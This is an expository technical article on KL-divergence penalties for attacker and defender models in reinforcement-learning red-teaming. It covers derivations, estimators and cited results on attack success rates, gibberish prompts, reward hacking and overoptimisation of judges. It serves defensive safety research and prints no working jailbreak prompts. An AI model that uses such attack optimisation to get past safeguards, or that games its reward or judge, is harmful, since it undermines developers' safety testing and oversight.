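# KL and fluency penalties on attacker and defender models in red-team reinforcement learning

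## How attacker and defender models are trained, and why they are held near a reference

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. For a language model, this involves searching for prompts that make it produce text its developers do not want, such as insults or dangerous instructions. People first did this by hand, and many still do. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version in which a second language model writes the prompts and learns to write more effective ones through reinforcement learning. Later work also trains the model under attack during the same run, so that it learns to resist the prompts as they appear.

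The attacker model writes prompts, and the defender model answers them. Developers usually penalise one or both for moving away from a reference model, most often a frozen copy of the model from before training. The weight of that penalty affects which attacks the attacker learns to write and how useful the defender remains.

### The training loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, used in several of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the text ends. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

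*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats a language model as a policy in the sense of reinforcement learning, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in any situation. For a language model, the situation is the beginning of a text, such as a question, and the model gives a probability for every possible continuation.

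The attacker takes an instruction, such as an objective to pursue, and writes a prompt. The defender replies to the prompt, and a judge scores the reply for harm. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter classifier to recognise offensive replies and used it as the judge. Their attacker targeted a chatbot two hundred times the classifier's size. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead used GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, to rate each reply between 0 and 1 using a rubric. A reply earned a high rating only if it addressed the attacker's objective and was harmful or detailed.

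That rating supplies the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The attacker's reward rises with the harm in the reply. If the defender is also being trained, its reward falls as the harm rises; Bullwinkel and colleagues set it to one minus the attacker's score. The attacker can learn without access to the internals of the judge or the defender, because the method needs only the texts and the score.

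Researchers report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attack prompts whose responses the judge counts as harmful. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, questions from an untrained attacker drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time, compared with more than 40% for the most aggressive trained attacker. The rate depends on the judge as much as on the attack. An attacker trained on one judge's scores may have learned that judge's quirks, so it helps that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1's ratings but measured success with a separate classifier. By that measure, their strongest attacker, given up to five conversation turns, succeeded against GPT-4.1 about 90% of the time.

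Policy-gradient methods turn a score into a change in the model's weights. They sample many texts, then raise the probability of the tokens in texts that did better than expected and lower it for texts that did worse. A text's advantage is the reward it earned minus the reward expected for it. Perez and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a second estimator, the critic, to predict the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) normally keeps the critic and also clips each update, so that a single batch cannot move a token's probability very far. Ziegler and colleagues used PPO, and so did *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), common in the newest work, drops the critic. It samples several texts for the same input, subtracts the group's mean reward from each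 text's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at one objective earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Clipping limits how far each step can move the model from the policy that produced the current batch, but not how far the model can move from its starting point over a few hundred steps.

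### Who learns and who stays fixed

In the oldest setup, only the attacker learns. The defender is fixed and can be a commercial model accessed through an API, as GPT-4.1 was for Bullwinkel and colleagues. Training produces a set of successful attack prompts, which developers can study or use as training data. Because the defender never changes, an attack that works early in the run keeps working until the end.

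The reverse arrangement trains only the defender, on attack prompts collected beforehand. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, compare this with the usual safety stage of a model's training. In their defender-only runs, the defender quickly became almost perfectly harmless against the training attacks, but this did not generalize to unfamiliar ones, which they attribute to overfitting.

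In joint training, both the attacker and the defender learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues use two separate models, freezing one while the other trains for ten steps, then switching. They found that the defender dominates if both start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones, so they train the attacker alone first. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, also alternate between two models. They replay past successful attacks to the defender from an archive, because a defender that adapts to current attacks can lose its resistance to earlier ones. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also describes two models with no shared parameters, and argues that their objectives are not exact opposites.

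Liu and colleagues train one model as both attacker and defender. The model receives the attacker's instruction and writes a prompt, then receives the defender's instruction and answers that prompt. Each role's reasoning is hidden from the other, so the defender never sees the attacker's plan. Because both roles share the same weights, the KL penalty uses the same reference and coefficient for both.

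### What reward alone permits

Unless the designers add a term for the prompt, the reward depends only on the judge's assessment of the defender's reply. A string of noise that draws out a harmful answer then gets the same reward as a sentence a person might type. Perez and colleagues cite earlier work that used a model's gradients to find such nonsensical strings. They wanted well-formed language instead, so that the failures they found would resemble ones that users may run into.

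Reinforcement learning can make even a fluent language model produce unnatural text, and the clearest early evidence comes from chatbots. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained dialogue models on rewards such as the user's good mood, the length of the conversation and whether the bot asked questions. Models trained only to maximize reward learned to ask a question in every turn and to use the maximum of 30 tokens each time, in phrases no English speaker would use. Attacker models can also stop doing their task. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that in multi-turn training the attacker often began answering the harmful objective itself instead of writing a prompt about it. They score the prompt separately for coherence and faithfulness to the objective, and set that score to zero when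 the output is formatted like an answer.

The other common failure is that the attacker keeps repeating one readable trick. Hong and colleagues explain that an attacker that always writes the same effective prompt has the same expected reward as one that writes a thousand different effective prompts. Training reinforces whichever effective prompt the attacker happens to find first, and the policy drifts toward producing it every time. In the 40% run of Perez and colleagues, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics and found that 86.3% of those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender fell under a single tactic.

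Repetition defeats the purpose of red-teaming, since developers learn about one vulnerability and miss the rest. It may also make the attacker less effective once the defender has fixed that vulnerability. Yu and colleagues tested the attacker from MAGIC, an earlier joint-training method, on four models it had not encountered in training. Its average success rate was 43.9% midway through training and 14.3% at the end, well below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. They were comparing MAGIC with their own system, so the size of the gap warrants some caution, but its direction is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

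A defender can cheat more easily, since refusing every request earns full reward if the reward depends only on avoiding harm. Latent adversarial training, another kind of safety training that perturbs a model's internal activations rather than its prompts, has produced something close to this. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, it made Llama-3.1-8B nearly harmless but cut the model's compliance with innocent requests that sound dangerous from 92.4% to 0.4%. The usual fix is to mix harmless requests into the training and reward the defender for answering them. Liu and colleagues, and later Yu and colleagues, also let the attacker disguise harmless requests and reward it when the defender wrongly refuses. To close another loophole, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, which would otherwise be an easy way to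 confuse the judge.

Even when training includes harmless requests, the safety reward does not measure most of the defender's abilities. The weights that determine whether the model refuses also affect how well it does arithmetic, follows formatting instructions and holds a conversation, so these abilities can decline without lowering the reward. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game's reward could lower the quality of open-ended conversation even when the model rarely refused without cause.

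### The reference policy

The common remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy, and to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model in training departs from it. This Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the trained policy gives its own texts higher probabilities than the reference would, and a coefficient, β, sets how much reward is subtracted for a given departure. The policy can still produce text that is unlikely under the reference, but training favors such text only if it earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

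The technique of penalising a model for departing from a reference came into language modelling from control theory. Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence models in 2017 and to chatbots in 2019. In the chatbot study, they trained new models on 14,232 existing exchanges between people and other bots, without letting the models try out replies during training, and penalised any departure from a pretrained dialogue model. The penalised models still optimised for the reward, but they did so with plausible sentences that were more polite and cheerful. Human raters gave them 3.24 for fluency on a seven-point scale, against 2.36 for models trained on reward alone. Compared with the pretrained model, though, training with the penalty improved only users' reactions to the bot and not the ratings of its quality, so in this case the penalty mostly kept reward training from damaging the model.

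Jaques and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts. One favours text to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, which keeps the output realistic. The other favours spreading probability over many outputs, which discourages repetition.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI brought the penalty into what became reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model trained on people's choices between texts. This learned reward is reliable only for texts like those people compared, so the penalty also keeps the policy's output similar to those texts. In the team's experiments with GPT-2, policies that moved further from the reference earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

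Even with the penalty on, the summarisers they trained by reinforcement learning alone, with 60,000 human labels, copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying was an easy way to be accurate, and the people judging the summaries seem to have checked for little else. The starting model already copied sometimes, so strengthening the habit presumably incurred little penalty. A KL penalty therefore offers limited protection against a policy that exploits its judge in ordinary prose.

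Perez and colleagues adopted the penalty for red teaming, citing both earlier groups and saying it would stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward output. The "invisible" questions came from a run that used the penalty at the lowest of the three strengths they tried. Two years later, Hong and colleagues described the same term as a way to keep prompts close to natural language and free of gibberish. A penalty setting that keeps prompts readable can easily fail to keep them varied.

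Bullwinkel and colleagues also apply the formula to the defender, using one loss with a KL term for whichever of the two models is being trained. They store everything a model learns in small add-on weight matrices, so switching these off recovers the reference without using extra memory. The defender's reference is a working assistant, and its developers want to keep nearly all of its behavior and change only the replies that attacks exploit.

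The attacker's starting model is valuable mainly because it writes readable text. Safety training can make a model refuse to write attacks. Yu and colleagues found that their model refused so many harmful objectives that they first had to fine-tune it on worked examples of rewriting. The attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues built from Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons before it answers, went from no successes to 79% on one standard set of harmful requests in a single turn. Its developers wanted most of that change, but the KL penalty applies to it anyway, because the penalty measures every kind of departure from the reference, whether the model has stopped refusing or stopped writing English. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that a heavier penalty weakens the attacker when the reference is bad at red teaming.

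The defender's penalty has a different limitation. It covers only the replies the defender gives during training, to attack prompts and to any harmless requests the developers included, so an ability that none of those prompts exercises can decline without increasing the penalty.

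## The KL penalty and the policy it produces

The formula for the KL penalty is simple enough that we can write down the policy a perfectly trained attacker would learn for a given reward and coefficient. That policy shows when an attacker should prefer a plain question, a clever rewording or a string of gibberish.

### What the divergence measures

Write π(y) for the probability that the trained policy gives to a text y, and π_ref(y) for the reference's probability of the same text. (Both depend on the input, which the notation leaves out.) The logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) is positive if training has made y more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over the texts that the trained policy writes:

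KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

With natural logarithms, the log-ratio is measured in nats. A log-ratio of one nat means the trained policy is about 2.7 times as likely as the reference to write the text, and 4.6 nats means about 100 times as likely. A single text can have a negative log-ratio, but the average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every text the same probability.

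Nobody can carry out a sum over every possible text. But a text's probability is a product over its tokens, so the log-ratio splits into one term per token:

log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] = Σ_t log [ π(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t) ]

where y_t is the token at position t and h_t is everything before it. Averaging one of these terms over the possible next tokens gives the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. The divergence between whole texts is therefore the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over texts that the trained policy writes. Training code estimates it from the tokens it has sampled.

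The per-token terms add up, so longer texts incur a larger penalty. A policy that departs from its reference by 0.05 nats per token accumulates 1 nat over a 20-token question and 10 nats over a 200-token prompt. The average covers only beginnings that the trained policy writes, so disagreement between the two models about how to continue any other beginning adds nothing to the penalty.

### Why the direction matters

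Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result. Suppose an attacker matches its reference 99% of the time and writes one particular gibberish string the other 1% of the time. The reference would produce that string once in a trillion attempts. The log-ratio for the string is log(0.01/10⁻¹²), or 23 nats. Weighted by 1%, it accounts for nearly all of the total divergence of 0.22 nats. If the reference gave the string a probability of exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite.

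An attacker could avoid gibberish but stop writing half of what the reference writes, and double the probability of everything else. Its KL divergence from the reference would be log 2, or 0.69 nats, however interesting the lost half was, because the divergence is averaged only over texts the trained policy still writes.

The opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference's texts. The attacker that writes gibberish 1% of the time now gets a penalty of only 0.01 nats, because the reference practically never writes that string and the formula registers only the 1% of probability taken from everything else. The penalty is infinite for the attacker that abandoned half of the reference's texts. A designer who mainly wants to keep attack prompts readable should therefore average over the trained policy, while one who mainly wants to preserve old behaviour has some reason to consider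 averaging over the reference.

Papers call the usual version, averaged over the trained policy, reverse KL, and the opposite version forward KL. Reverse KL is also more practical, as *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, because it needs samples from the model in training, which reinforcement learning draws anyway, while forward KL needs samples from the reference. When *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two on mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the output more random than mathematics requires. This may not hold for attackers, which benefit from some randomness. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), which trains attackers against a periodically retrained defender, uses reverse KL and gives readability as the reason.

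GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual labels for reverse and forward KL mislead when applied to language models. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on one cluster of outputs, and forward KL "mass-covering". These labels come from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks. A model flexible enough to match the target will match it under either divergence, so its outputs depend on the target that the reward and the penalty jointly define.

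### Deriving the tilted policy

For an attacker facing a fixed defender, let R(y) be the score that prompt y earns on average over the defender's possible replies. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence. Written as a single sum over texts, it is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · { R(y) − β · log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] }

Since R(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(R(y)/β), taking −β outside the sum lets the reward join the reference inside one logarithm:

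J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log { π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) ] }

This has the form of a KL divergence, except that the values in square brackets need not add up to 1 and so do not form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total fixes that. Call the total Z, so that Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), and define the tilted policy as

π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The square brackets then equal Z · π_tilt(y), and the objective becomes

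J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_tilt)

Z does not depend on π, and the remaining divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_tilt, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum. This result predates its use with language models. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits it to a 2010 paper by Peters and colleagues and to later work in reinforcement learning.

If the policy can represent any distribution over texts and Z is finite, training with the penalty amounts to imitating a target distribution, which is the reference with each text's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled. A very large β makes all the multipliers close to 1 and leaves the reference nearly unchanged. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring texts. A text to which the reference assigns zero probability keeps zero probability at every β. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan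 (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, make the same point that targets of this kind can preserve or reweight what the reference already does but cannot add to it.

### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, a belief about what texts to write before accounting for reward, and the factor exp(R/β) is the evidence. The tilted policy is the belief that results from updating the prior on this evidence.

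Their proof sets β to 1 and assumes that rewards are never positive, so that exp(R(y)) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability of some event given the text. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of texts given that the event happened is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)). Other values of β only rescale R. The assumption about sign is a minor restriction when the reward has a maximum, because subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the tilted policy unchanged. In their example, R is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and the posterior is exactly the distribution produced by sampling from the reference and discarding offensive texts.

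An attacker's reward is usually the success score itself, not its logarithm, so the tilted attacker differs from the reference with its failed prompts removed and can be far more aggressive. The coefficient β controls how heavily the evidence counts. Halving β squares exp(R/β), which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. If expected reward is the only objective, the best policy writes the single highest-scoring text every time, even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. They also point to methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning and still keep the model fluent, and conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds because of the divergence term. They concede that their account gives little help in choosing β.

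The choice of β decides whether the argument works. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and find that the target can itself put nearly all its probability on a single text. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a text's relative probability by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. A theorem in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes too far in concluding that the model cannot collapse. It is correct that the optimum gives every output some probability if the reference does, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition, and no one will ever see a text that unlikely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more accurately describes maximising expected reward as pushing toward collapse, and the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

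### When one text overtakes another

Comparing two texts under the tilted policy is easy, because Z cancels:

π_tilt(b) / π_tilt(a) = [ π_ref(b) / π_ref(a) ] · exp[ (R_b − R_a) / β ]

Suppose text b earns more reward than text a but is less likely under the reference. They are equally likely under the tilted policy when this ratio is 1. Taking logarithms and solving for β gives the threshold:

β = (R_b − R_a) / ( log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b) )

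The numerator is the extra reward from b, and the denominator is how much lower b's log-probability is under the reference model, so the threshold is measured in reward per nat. The tilted policy gives more probability to b when β is below the threshold and to a when β is above it. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two peaks. One had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.13, and the more probable peak switched as they lowered β from 0.15 to 0.10.

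When two texts earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference, whatever the value of β. If two phrasings of an attack work equally often and one is 100 times as likely under the reference, the tilted attacker uses it 100 times as often. Hong and colleagues described an indifference in which one effective prompt earns as much as a thousand. The penalty removes this indifference, because the optimal policy spreads over all thousand prompts in proportion to their probabilities under the reference. Lowering β does not make that distribution more even.

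### An example with three prompts

In this example with invented numbers, an attacker can write only three prompts, and its reward is the prompt's success rate. A plain question has a probability of 0.99 under the reference model and succeeds 5% of the time. A fluent reframing has a probability of 0.01 and succeeds 60% of the time. A gibberish string has a probability of 10⁻¹² and always succeeds.

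As β falls, the reframing becomes more likely than the plain question at β = 0.55/4.6, or about 0.12. The gibberish becomes more likely than the reframing at β = 0.4/23, or about 0.017. Between those two values, the reframing is the most likely of the three. The table gives the tilted policy at five values of β, with its success rate and its distance from the reference.

| β | Plain question | Fluent reframing | Gibberish | Success rate | KL (nats) |
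|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 71% | 0% | 44% | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 60% | 4.6 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 62% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 27.6 |

At β = 1 the attacker stays close to the reference policy, and its success rate is within half a percentage point of the reference's. At 0.1 it mostly writes the reframing, and only about four in a billion of its outputs are gibberish. At 0.01 nearly all of its outputs are gibberish, yet a designer who looked only at the success rate would choose this setting.

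This follows from each prompt's net value, which is its reward minus the KL penalty. An attacker that always wrote the gibberish string would have a KL divergence of 27.6 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 2.76 units of reward, nearly three times the maximum reward. At β = 0.01 it would be only 0.28, leaving a net value of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for an attacker that always wrote the reframing.

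In the same example, the resulting policy depends heavily on the form of the reward. Sampling prompts from the reference and discarding the failures, as in Korbak and colleagues' example, would produce a distribution of 89% plain questions and 11% reframings, with a success rate of about 11%. The policy also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under forward KL is proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. A β of 0.1 kept gibberish out under reverse KL, but with the same β under forward KL, 89% of the policy's prompts are gibberish.

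GX-Chen and colleagues also use the threshold formula to counter collapse. They adjust the reward of every text above a chosen cutoff so that all of these texts are equally likely under the optimal policy. This improved both quality and variety in their experiments with language models and with models that generate molecules. An attacker would need a further safeguard, because the adjustment exactly cancels the penalty on unlikely text. With a cutoff of 0.5 and β at 0.1, gibberish would rise to the same share as the reframing, about 42% each.

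With a real attacker, any particular long prompt has a tiny probability under the reference, so the three prompts are better treated as three families whose members earn similar rewards. The same arithmetic applies, but a family of gibberish strings is more likely than any single member. If 10,000 such strings worked, each with a probability of 10⁻¹², gibberish would overtake the reframing at a β of about 0.029 instead of 0.017.

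A long random string, however, is likely to have a probability far below one in a trillion. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used an automated search to find token sequences that a reward model scored highly. The best had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Meta's Llama 2-chat. With the rewards in the example, a string that unlikely would overtake the reframing only if β were below about 0.0003. Short bursts of noise attached to a fluent prompt are a more realistic danger, since they lower the log-probability by far fewer nats.

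Training may also fail to reach the optimum. An attacker will almost never sample a string that has a one-in-a-trillion chance under its reference, so it can only move toward that string gradually, through intermediate texts that also earn reward. Yun and colleagues report a related difficulty with a method that trains the model to match the tilted policy directly, by penalising the squared difference between the log-probabilities the two assign to a prompt. The method can learn from stored past attacks, which helps it cover more of the tilted policy, but its attackers still concentrated on easy-to-find prompts, such as variations on locating someone's home address, and rarely reached harder ones.

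### Whether the penalty stops exploitation of reward errors

So far the reward has been the true success rate, but a real judge makes mistakes. Most research on whether the penalty keeps a policy from exploiting those mistakes has used assistants trained from human preferences, where the judge is a learned reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of replies, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its gold score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept improving. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d · (a − b · log d),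 where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on the policy's divergence from the reference, not on the penalty. The penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. This matches the derivation above, where the tilted policy has the highest possible proxy score for its distance from the reference and the gold score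 does not appear in the formula.

This result may not generalise. Gao and colleagues warn that it may be sensitive to their training settings, and PPO's clipping already slowed the policy's movement in every run. They also caution against using KL to compare different methods, because picking the best of n samples reaches a given gold score at a much smaller divergence than reinforcement learning does, and some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold score.

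The square root in these curves follows if the rewards of the reference policy's texts are normally distributed. Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence between the two distributions is σ²/(2β²), so the gain in reward is σ · √(2 · KL). Korbak and colleagues listed the roughly linear relation between reward and √KL among the facts that their Bayesian account did not yet explain.

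Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extend this to a reward learned from limited data. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and annotators compare M pairs of responses chosen without knowledge of the rewards. A policy with a divergence of at most K can then improve the true reward by no more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

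where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point, a larger divergence buys real improvement. Past that point the comparisons hold no more information, and further movement risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data: raising pM from a thousand to a million roughly doubles it, from about 7 nats to 14, and lifts the attainable gain by about 40%.

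Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. The advice to match the divergence to the data does not transfer directly to red teaming, where the judge is often a general model following a rubric, so there is no M to put into the formula. The right distance still depends on how good the judge is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) concludes more generally, in a related model, that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective ends in catastrophe. Under those conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

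Kwa and colleagues prove that a small divergence does not always guarantee safety. They split the proxy reward into true utility plus an error, and their result depends on how often the reference's own texts have extremely large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the utility is not, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small divergence but no more utility than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

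The construction makes enormous errors slightly more common. Suppose that an error exceeds t with probability t⁻³. A policy that raises the chance of errors above 1,000 to 1% adds at least 10 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 texts gets the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, larger errors are so much rarer that the same gain requires about 10 nats however large the errors are. In the earlier derivation, a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite at every β, so there is no tilted policy to converge to.

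The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. They also prove that lowering β toward zero raises the optimal policy's utility without bound if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. The scores from two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. A policy that wrote their best search-generated string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2-chat by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in reward.

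However, Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall with reward models that were probably light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails here. The features that lead a reward model to score a reply too highly may also make the reply worse, in which case selecting for error lowers utility directly. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human preferences has worked as well as it has.

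Attackers are mostly safe from the catastrophic failure. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules it out, and the judges that Yun and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues use give scores between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy's average score can exceed its reference's by at most √(KL/2), so a policy within 0.02 nats of its reference can gain at most 0.1.

The penalty can handle some of the ordinary judge errors that remain, but not others. In the three-prompt example, if the judge wrongly gives full marks to gibberish, a coefficient above 0.017 keeps the attacker mostly away from it. But suppose a fourth prompt has the same reference probability as the reframing, and the judge scores it 0.9 because it mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one. The tilted attacker writes this false success about 20 times as often as the real attack at β = 0.1, and still 1.35 times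 as often at β = 1. No coefficient makes the real attack more likely than the false success, because both have the same reference probability and the judge scores the false success higher.

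## How the penalty is computed and what a coefficient means

The derivation of the tilted policy used the exact KL divergence, but a training program has to estimate it from the texts sampled for each update. Programs also differ in where they insert the estimate and how they rescale the reward. Each of these choices changes how a coefficient such as 0.01 affects an attacker or a defender.

### Subtracting the penalty from the reward

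In the older method, usual with PPO, the program subtracts the penalty from the reward. For every token the model writes, it takes the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference and multiplies it by β. The judge gives one score for the whole text, but the penalty varies from token to token. Self-RedTeam, the self-play system that Liu and colleagues built, works this way. Before normalisation, the advantage of the token at position t is

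A_t = R − β · Σ_{i ≥ t} log [ π(y_i | h_i) / π_ref(y_i | h_i) ]

where R is the reward for the text and the sum runs from position t to the end. The formula leaves out earlier tokens because the token at t cannot affect them. It includes later ones because an odd word near the start of a prompt can commit the attacker to an odd continuation, and the penalty for that continuation should count against the word that led to it.

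When it updates the weights, the program treats the log-ratios as fixed numbers, just like the judge's score.

### Adding it to the loss

GRPO popularised adding the penalty to the loss instead, which training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. The program differentiates the penalty itself, finding how a small change in each weight would change it. Perez and colleagues also put their penalty in the loss, using the KL divergence between full next-token distributions. That calculation covers the whole vocabulary at every position and takes a lot of memory, so many programs compute the penalty using only the token the model sampled.

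*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three ways of estimating the divergence from samples. The table gives each estimator's formula and its value for two tokens, where r is the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the trained policy's.

| Estimator | Formula | Token 10 times as likely as under the reference | Token a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 2.30 | −2.30 |
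| k2 | ½ (log r)² | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 1.40 | 6.70 |

The first estimator, k1, is the log-ratio itself. It is unbiased because its average is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values can be negative and vary widely. The second, k2, squares the logarithm, which makes every value positive but introduces some bias. The third, k3, adds r − 1 to k1. This offsets some of the variation without changing the average, because r averages 1 over the policy's own samples, provided the policy can produce everything the reference can.

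Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2 was off by only 0.2%. With a true divergence of 0.5 nats, k2 was off by 25%, and the gap in standard deviation narrowed to 2 times the true value for k1 against 1.7 times for k3. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute this as a general claim in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, because k3 can have infinite variance when the two distributions differ greatly in their tails. This weakens the case for k3 in red teaming, where a successful attacker may end up many nats from its reference.

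Another way to reduce the noise is Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a sampled quantity with its exact conditional average. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) applies this to language models by calculating the divergence over all possible next tokens at each position the policy reaches, much as Perez and colleagues did.

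### When the gradient is wrong

Schulman compared how well the estimators measure KL. Training depends on the gradient, which describes how small changes to the weights raise or lower a quantity. An estimator can give the correct KL on average and still have a gradient that is wrong on average.

The clearest case is k1 in the loss. The reference's log-probability does not depend on the weights being trained, so its gradient is zero. That leaves the gradient of the policy's own log-probability, which averages zero over the policy's samples because probabilities always add up to 1. The penalty therefore adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with this penalty at β = 0.5 behaved almost exactly like one trained without a penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron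 and colleagues, 2025) reports unstable training in larger models, at three of the four coefficients tested for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and at some of them for Qwen2.5-7B. A designer who made this mistake with an attacker and saw gibberish might raise β, which would only add more noise.

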